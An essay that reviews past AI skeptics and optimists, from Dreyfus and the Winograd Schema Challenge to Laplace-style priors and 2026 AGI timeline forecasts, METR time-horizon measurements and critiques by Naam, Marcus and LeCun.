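The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. He got the job through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers there. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

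Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began with the assumption behind the early optimism. Researchers had written programs for simple tasks and believed that harder tasks differed only in complexity, so that more programming of the same kind would eventually cover everything. Dreyfus replied that people handle information in three ways that step-by-step rules leave out:

| Dreyfus's term | An example |
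|---|---|
| Fringe consciousness | A chess player senses that one side of the board is worth studying before checking any moves there |
| Ambiguity tolerance | A listener gets the point of a vague remark without making every word precise |
| Essence/accident discrimination | A student sees which details of a problem matter and ignores the rest |

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four types. He thought computers could manage rote associations and simple formal problems, but not formal problems too large to search completely, such as chess, or informal ones, such as everyday conversation. He wrote that progress on the last two types would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the brain.

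Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues are also impressed, especially by what he wrote about ambiguity and context. Dreyfus also noticed that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. His mocking tone didn't help his case, and AI researchers hardly answered him. Muehlhauser found that those who did often misrepresented what he had written.

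Dreyfus's most famous embarrassment was over chess. In his report he pointed out that chess programs still played badly and that one had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965, and his description of them was accurate.

But Dreyfus had also tried to explain why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert called the explanation "nothing but muddle" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that Dreyfus couldn't imagine how a particular algorithm would work and took this as a reason to think none would. Dreyfus had understood how people play chess, but Deep Blue later proved Papert right by playing a different way. It examined about 200 million positions a second and had nothing resembling fringe consciousness.

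Whether his argument covers machines that learn depends on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks he meant one programmed with explicit rules. Armstrong and colleagues take him more literally, because he ended by recommending "non-digital automata". His wording favours the literal reading, since he asked for a different kind of machine, not a different way of programming it. Language models run on digital chips and handle ambiguous sentences well, which refutes the literal version of his argument. But programs became good at ambiguity only after engineers stopped writing the rules by hand, which supports the narrower version about explicit rules.

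The skeptics' record on chess is also mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network picked out moves worth examining, which is roughly what Dreyfus had said fringe consciousness does in human players. AlphaZero therefore needed to examine only about a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program, which it beat.

By 1988 the Dreyfus brothers were treating neural networks as a separate school of AI, whose researchers used statistics to study learning while the other school used logic to study problem solving. They were friendlier to the neural network school, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have neither and still generalise well enough to discuss almost any subject. They also make mistakes that no person would make,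 so a weaker form of the doubt still holds.

### Kassan and the two committees

Kassan's 2006 essay is a good test of skepticism because it makes many claims. Kassan wrote that no one had created a computer model of the worm's nervous system. Taken literally, this was already false, since the Hiroshima group had published its virtual worm in 2004. If he meant a faithful model, he was right, and the claim is still true today.

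He also called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI. Because he said "thus far", this was a fair description of AI in 2006. But elsewhere he tried to show why the barrier would remain, using a pair of sentences that the computer scientist Terry Winograd devised in the early 1970s. In Kassan's version, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". Changing the verb from "advocated" to "feared" changes the meaning of "they" from the group to the committee.

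Both sentences have the same structure, so a reader can't settle this by grammar and has to know something about committees and parades. Kassan concluded that a program would have to understand the sentence before it could analyse it, and analyse it before it could understand it.

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed turning such pairs into a test of machine intelligence called the Winograd Schema Challenge. The test seemed hard to cheat, because a program that relied on grammar alone would do no better than guessing. At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of 60 questions correctly, short of the 90% needed to win the $25,000 prize.

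Two years later Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simple method using a language model, which gives a probability to any piece of text. Their program wrote out each sentence twice, replacing "they" with "the committee" in one version and "the group" in the other. It then compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. For example, if "feared violence" was four times as likely after "because the committee" as after "because the group", the program would answer that "they" meant the committee.

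Scores on a standard set of 273 questions rose quickly:

| Year | Program | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google's language models | 64% |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, after further training on about 40,000 similar questions | 90% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, without such training | 88 to 90% |

OpenAI found that 132 of the 273 questions had appeared in some form in GPT-3's training text. When it left out the suspect questions, the score fell by less than three percentage points, so memorising doesn't explain most of the result. Two of Levesque's collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote a 2022 review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepted that programs had beaten the test but not that the programs had common sense.

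Kassan was right that the sentences require knowledge of the world, but he was wrong to call the problem circular, because a program doesn't have to finish analyzing the grammar before it starts on the meaning. It can compare two complete readings and pick the more likely one.

### Checking Kassan's arithmetic

To show how far AI was from the brain, Kassan imagined a neural network with three layers of 64 units. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the output units also connect to one another. He wrote that such a network could have up to about 17 million connections. The correct count is

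64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 63 = 12,224.

The first two terms are the connections between layers, and the last is those among the output units, each of which links to the 63 others. Kassan's figure is almost exactly 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, or 16,777,216, so he seems to have multiplied where he should have added.

He then compared this network with the human cortex, which he credited with 10¹⁵ synapses. At his 10,000 numbers per synapse and one per artificial connection, the ratio is

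10¹⁵ × 10,000 / 17,000,000 ≈ 600 billion.

Under his own assumptions, the correct number of connections gives a ratio of about 800 trillion, so his mistake understated the cortex's complexity relative to the network by a factor of about 1,400. He had claimed a ratio of "at least" 600 billion, so the error doesn't undermine his conclusion.

The next table repeats the calculation for a network with a trillion weights, about the size of the largest network with a published weight count. The last column drops the assumption about 10,000 numbers and counts each synapse as one.

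| Network | Connections | Ratio with 10,000 numbers per synapse | Ratio with one number per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassan's, by his count | 17 million | 600 billion | 60 million |
| Kassan's, counted correctly | 12,224 | 800 trillion | 80 billion |
| A large network of 2026 | 1 trillion | 10 million | 1,000 |

On Kassan's assumptions, the gap has shrunk by a factor of about 80 million in twenty years, but the cortex is still 10 million times more complicated. Most of the remaining gap comes from his assumption of 10,000 numbers per synapse. With about 33,000 synapses per neuron, each neuron needs more than 300 million. Spieler and colleagues matched the firing of a simulated rat neuron with about 8,000 numbers. If 8,000 were enough for each of Kassan's 30 billion neurons, the cortex would be 240 times more complicated. That is probably too low, since human neurons may be more complex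 and the simulated neuron didn't learn.

A ratio that can be 240 or 10 million isn't much use for forecasting, and it doesn't measure ability. The networks that passed Winograd's test were many millions of times simpler than a cortex by Kassan's count. Kassan himself also pointed out that some animals with brains as large as ours or larger can't talk.

### Programs that nobody writes line by line

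Kassan also estimated that a program to simulate the cortex, at one line of code per synapse, would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows and contain about 20 trillion errors. He put the chance of finishing it at "effectively zero".

By the same reasoning, a network with a trillion weights would be 25,000 times the size of Windows and have about 20 billion errors. Companies build such networks anyway, because training sets the weights and nobody has to type them in. Kassan saw that nearly all the complexity might lie in the data, but he thought the difference between program and data was unimportant, when it was the most important part of the problem.

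His complaint about testing has held up better. A grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares can show about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns, so nobody can try a network on all of them. Nobody can try an adding program on every pair of large numbers either, but programmers can prove that it works because they know what each step is for. Developers of neural networks can only test samples and retrain the network when it fails, and they still can't guarantee what it will do next.

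Kassan thought nobody would know how to use unlimited computing power. He was right about language until the transformer appeared in 2017, but he was already wrong about images, since AlexNet's training method and basic layout dated from the 1980s. He was also right to expect little from Cyc and to say that experts don't work by following explicit rules.

### Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks has done more than any other skeptic here to make himself accountable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

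In January, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He did another review this summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), and declared seven predictions correct before their dates arrived. Nineteen are still open, and five of those say that something won't happen before 2050. The table shows some of the predictions that bear on AI:

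| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Brooks counts language models |
| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context | 2023 in a lab, 2025 in use | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | 2028 | None exists, so Brooks has called it early |
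| A driverless taxi with free choice of stops in part of one big US city | 2032 | Waymo appears to offer this |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks admits his misses, but two of these verdicts are debatable. Language models are deep neural networks, so it is odd to count them as what came after deep learning. Brooks also admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

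The taxi is the more serious case. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, and most of them would probably say that the prediction has failed. Brooks disagrees because people at Waymo can send instructions to a car that can't handle a situation, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for human help at once that they blocked junctions. This is good evidence that the cars aren't fully independent. Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the promised thing but fall short of it. An optimist could use the same category to rescue a failed forecast, so it would be better if someone other than Brooks judged his predictions.

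A "no earlier than" prediction also has an advantage, because it fails only if the technology arrives early and stays correct if the technology never arrives. Until somebody builds AGI, forecasts that it will come by a certain year can only fail. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would have an excellent record so far. Brooks earned more credit than that because he chose nearer dates and many people in 2018 expected the robots and taxis much sooner.

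His less precise warnings are harder to judge. Brooks wrote in 2018 that AGI "isn't coming any time soon" and told journalists not to ask him in ten years where it was, which suggests checking in 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". He had said only that a winter might come, but two years later it had not, and he was writing about massive investments and the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years.

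### Chances close to zero

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, also publishes yearly predictions. By his own count, 16 of his 17 most confident predictions for 2025 came true. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. OpenAI came close to publicly disagreeing in September 2026. Scoring this forecast will require choosing a definition of AGI, since more than a fifth of the researchers in October's small poll thought AGI already existed.

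Other skeptics have given probabilities. In October 2022 an AI researcher argued in an online essay that the chance of AGI by 2050 was under 1%. He wrote that machines had no working memory, that few recent discoveries in AI had lasted, and that nobody had a usable definition of AGI. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't establish a specific probability, and the 1% was just what he took "slim" to mean.

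Nobody can confirm that forecast before 2050, but the essay's claim about memory is easier to check. The essay described transformers as mixing all their input together, with no sense of what came first. In the transformers behind chatbots, each word draws only on the words before it, and a chatbot can use a detail from many pages earlier in the conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the essay appeared. The objection had some basis, though, since GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

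A forum post from October 2025 went further and put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. In the discussion below it, the author mentioned ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which people scored close to 100% and the best AI systems under 30%. By the end of that year, a system had passed 50%. This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, though the new score doesn't refute the forecast.

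The main disagreement was about speed. The author thought language models wouldn't lead to AGI, and that even if researchers soon found a better approach, seven years would be too short to turn it into AGI. A critic replied that almost nobody had taken language models seriously in 2018, and seven years later they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author answered that those seven years still hadn't produced AGI. That is true, but one disappointing seven-year period isn't enough evidence to be nearly certain that the next won't go better, as a forecast below 0.1% requires.

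Suppose a reader trusts this skeptic and a second forecaster equally at the start. The skeptic gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2032 and the second forecaster gives it 10%. Bayes' rule shows how the reader's trust should change if everything depends on this one result:

| What happens by 2032 | Trust in the skeptic | Trust in the second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 53% | 47% |
| AGI | 1% | 99% |

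If AGI doesn't arrive, the skeptic gains almost nothing, because both forecasters thought that was the likely result. To justify such extreme confidence with a track record, a forecaster would have to give similar odds on hundreds of separate questions and almost never be wrong. Dalrymple was reckless to allow only a 0.2% chance that he was wrong about the worm, and the 2025 post allowed less than half that chance of error.

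## How much should this history change a forecast made today?

Past failures alone can't justify giving AGI less than a 0.1% chance over the next few years. The simplest rule for learning from a run of failures gives about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. But that estimate depends heavily on how people count the failures, and even careful versions of the rule leave out everything machines can already do.

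### Seventy failures in a row

The rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that, before the first day, every chance of a sunrise from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Her confidence should then equal the share of days with a sunrise after she adds two imaginary days to her records, one with a sunrise and one without.

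For AGI, count each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as a failed attempt. After n failed years, the records show one imaginary success in n + 2 years, so the chance of AGI next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3) the year after, and so on. Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels almost everything and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore

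m / (n + m + 1).

Seventy years have passed since 1956, so the chance for the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| What counts as an attempt | Failures so far | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since 1800 | 226 | 10 | 4% |
| Each year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Each year since 2000 | 26 | 10 | 27% |
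| Each year since AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| Each doubling of computing power since 1956 | 56 | 20 | 26% |

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried 1800 because of the industrial revolution, and 2000 because computers as powerful as a brain became affordable around then. The last row assumes that the computing power behind the largest AI systems doubled every two years until 2012, has doubled every six months since, and will keep doing so.

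Counting research effort instead of calendar years can raise the chance even more. Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 when he treated each calendar year as an attempt, and 71% when he treated each year of one researcher's work as an attempt. To get 71% from the formula, he must have expected about two and a half times as much research in those 16 years as in all the years before them.

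All these figures assume that nobody has built AGI. Anyone who thinks it arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas does, would reject that assumption.

### A less hopeful starting point

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His main objection to Laplace's rule is that its initial estimates are absurdly high. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. A forecast that starts there will still be too high after seventy years without AGI.

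He therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, one version of his method gives

m / (N + n + m − 1)

for the next m years after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice. He reached this range by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. For example, he listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements and found that the median one took 75 years.

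| Chance in the first year | Ten years from 1956 | Ten years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Someone who expected from the start that AGI would be hard learns little from seventy years without it. If their initial estimate was 1/300, the failures lower their forecast by only about a fifth. They should lower it much more for someone who expected AGI almost immediately, but few people today need that correction. Davidson similarly concludes that, within his method, a chance of AGI below about 5% by 2036 comes mostly from expecting, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

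He also counted attempts by growth in research and in computing power. These were his results for AGI by 2036, as he calculated them in 2021:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three methods a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. After adjusting them for the failures so far, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

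Davidson deliberately designed his method to ignore how close machines have come to AGI. He thought this made his short-term figures too high in 2021, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but in late 2026 it may make them too low.

Bayes' rule can combine the historical record with evidence from today's systems. Suppose a reader starts with a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years and judges that machines as good as today's are five times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away than if it isn't. Her estimate rises to 12%. If she thinks they are twenty times as likely, it rises to 35%. Starting from Laplace's 12%, the same two judgments would raise her estimate to 41% and 74%. So her opinion of today's systems can easily affect her forecast more than the seventy-year record does.

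### What forecasters expect in late 2026

The best-known forecasts range from next year to 2050, partly because they predict different things. Lee (2026) compares several of their definitions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The latest date is the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. It is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely.

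One of the earliest dates for AGI comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. The last of its nine predictions in October was "AGI 2027". Lee points out that nobody can score this properly without a definition. Benaich does score his own predictions, though, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years as recently as December 2025. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a machine that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity. Almost no physicist would pass that either. The same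 article quotes a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. OpenAI's target is for a machine that does AI research, and it appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Forecaster and date | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | AGI that beats specialists in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
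| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | A "general AI system" that, among other things, passes a long Turing test and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Between January 2027 and January 2028 |
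| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Its forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development, have changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier, and Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

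Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their timelines again in November, mainly because of one report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. They deserve credit for admitting that the model was wrong, though they hadn't worked out why it failed. But a forecast that can move so far because of one report isn't very stable.

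Other people who take fast progress seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

Many of these forecasters have something to gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI, Benaich invests in it, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for a slowdown, and early dates help that cause.

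These interests are a reason to check the forecasts, not to assume they are wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same way would put AGI as late as 2035. That is a rough guide at best, since Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

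### The evidence that earlier optimists lacked

In 1957 Simon could list impressive things programs had done, but he had no common scale for comparing a proof in logic with a game of checkers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built one for software tasks. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

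GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, and METR put a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

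Scores on hard tests have risen just as sharply. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra solved 42 of 43, though Epoch had corrected the set in between. ARC-AGI-3 puts a person or program into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score among leading models was under 1% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September.

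People also use these systems in paid work. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Those figures may well be too high, and METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge this, gave the lowest answers of any group. Sales are stronger evidence, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026. He also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

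The newest evidence is about AI research itself. A METR team studied Anthropic's work for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

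When I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1959, he could only imagine this kind of feedback.

### Where the measurements fall short

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them well. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't give a date for AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

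The usual figure also allows a model to fail half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested a simple model of what happens at higher standards. If a program is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/H),

where H is its 50% time horizon. With an H of 16 hours, the program would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes would therefore see a much less capable machine than the headline suggests.

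Test scores also depend on the software around the model. The 63% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the foundation's standard set-up. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Comparing that score with July's 30% would overstate the model's progress, because part of the gain came from the software.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is even less certain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the test scores are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would exaggerate the later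 speed-up.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Coders who finish their work sooner may still have to wait for experiments to run, so a company can speed up far less than its coders do.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR also depends on companies for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. It sometimes disagrees with those companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. Still, the AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly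 because of a report whose best evidence is not public.

### Today's skeptics

The best case against near-term AGI now relies on recent data about AI use rather than on the failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the test results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores are more than 30 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

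Naam argues from data on current systems and how fast they are improving, not from old forecasts. An optimist can reply that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam answers that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than that, at least at OpenAI between June and October.

That is a short period at one company, and the 80% standard may also hide progress. If a fifth of even the shortest tasks failed because the instructions were unclear, no model could reach 80% at any length, however good it became at long tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear and impossible tasks, but such adjustments are uncertain. OpenAI's own estimate of success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Even so, Naam has shown that test scores are a poor guide to how long a machine can work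 unsupervised in an office.

He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Both could be right, because the extra spending could have gone to staff and experiments.

Ord doubts that the inputs to AI can keep growing as they have, and he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. The computing power behind AI has grown far faster than the economy, and no company can keep that up indefinitely. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the current trend into the 2030s. It is a weaker reason to doubt a forecast for 2027 or 2028, because companies have already committed much of the money.

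Yann LeCun, who built the digit reader of 1989, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, because he thinks a machine needs to learn how the physical world works and plan its actions in it. If he is right, extrapolating from language models will give the wrong date. But researchers could also find the missing method sooner than expected, perhaps with help from the models he criticises. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does require planning in unfamiliar worlds, though these are far simpler than a real kitchen.

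Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI and has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside what they were trained on. He has been less convincing about mathematics, where, according to Todd, he called a 2025 forecast of rapid progress "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, though mathematicians haven't fully checked it yet. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey had expected something like this in about 2054. But a proof is either right or wrong, so success in mathematics doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about situations where it's hard to tell whether an answer is right.

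Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving research, argued from history in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When an interviewer asked him about the bottlenecks, he replied, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). At Tesla he had found that getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and that getting to 99.9% took as much again.

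Driverless cars are a more useful precedent than the programs of the 1950s because, like today's AI systems, they run on neural networks and gave impressive demonstrations early. They may be too pessimistic a precedent, since one bad mistake by a car can kill someone, while a coding agent can often test its code and try again. Karpathy's forecast is also a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since he made it.

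### Are these the same forecasts as in the 1960s?

In some ways today's forecasts resemble the old ones. The predicted dates are near, confidence has again risen after striking demonstrations, and many of the forecasters know one another. Mother Jones describes the people who fear an AI takeover as a small world, much like the futurists who supplied so many forecasts in the 1990s. If ten of them move their dates after reading the same report, they add little independent evidence.

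The most worrying resemblance between early AI and today's is that both have done best on tasks where a computer can often check the answer. The early successes came in logic and games, and today's fastest progress is in mathematics and coding. Naam's figures suggest that messier work is again lagging behind.

The differences between those earlier forecasts and today's are at least as important. Simon and Newell needed a new program for each kind of problem, whereas one language model can write code, translate and discuss a legal contract. So far, companies have been able to afford the computing power that better language models need, but no one could ever afford what better versions of Simon's search programs needed. Good had to keep moving his predicted dates later, while surveyed researchers have moved theirs earlier. Today's forecasters also make many short-term predictions, most of which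 have been too cautious in the past two years.

The old record also contains fewer independent failures than it seems to. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, largely because they had learned from the earlier failures. He knows of no expert survey on the subject between 1972 and 2005. The badly wrong forecasts therefore came mostly from one generation of AI researchers, though a few people, such as Lenat, repeated the mistake later.

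The failed forecasts of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about 2027, and to allow for obstacles that nobody has noticed yet. But they are weak evidence that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next ten years, because today's forecasts, unlike those, are based on a measured trend.

In 1977, as Muehlhauser recounts, McCarthy said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. AI companies now spend far more than 0.3 of a Manhattan Project every year, but it is harder to say whether they still need Einsteins to make conceptual breakthroughs. Hassabis thinks continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning remain unsolved, although he expects AGI by 2029. The AI Futures Project expects machines to make the breakthroughs.
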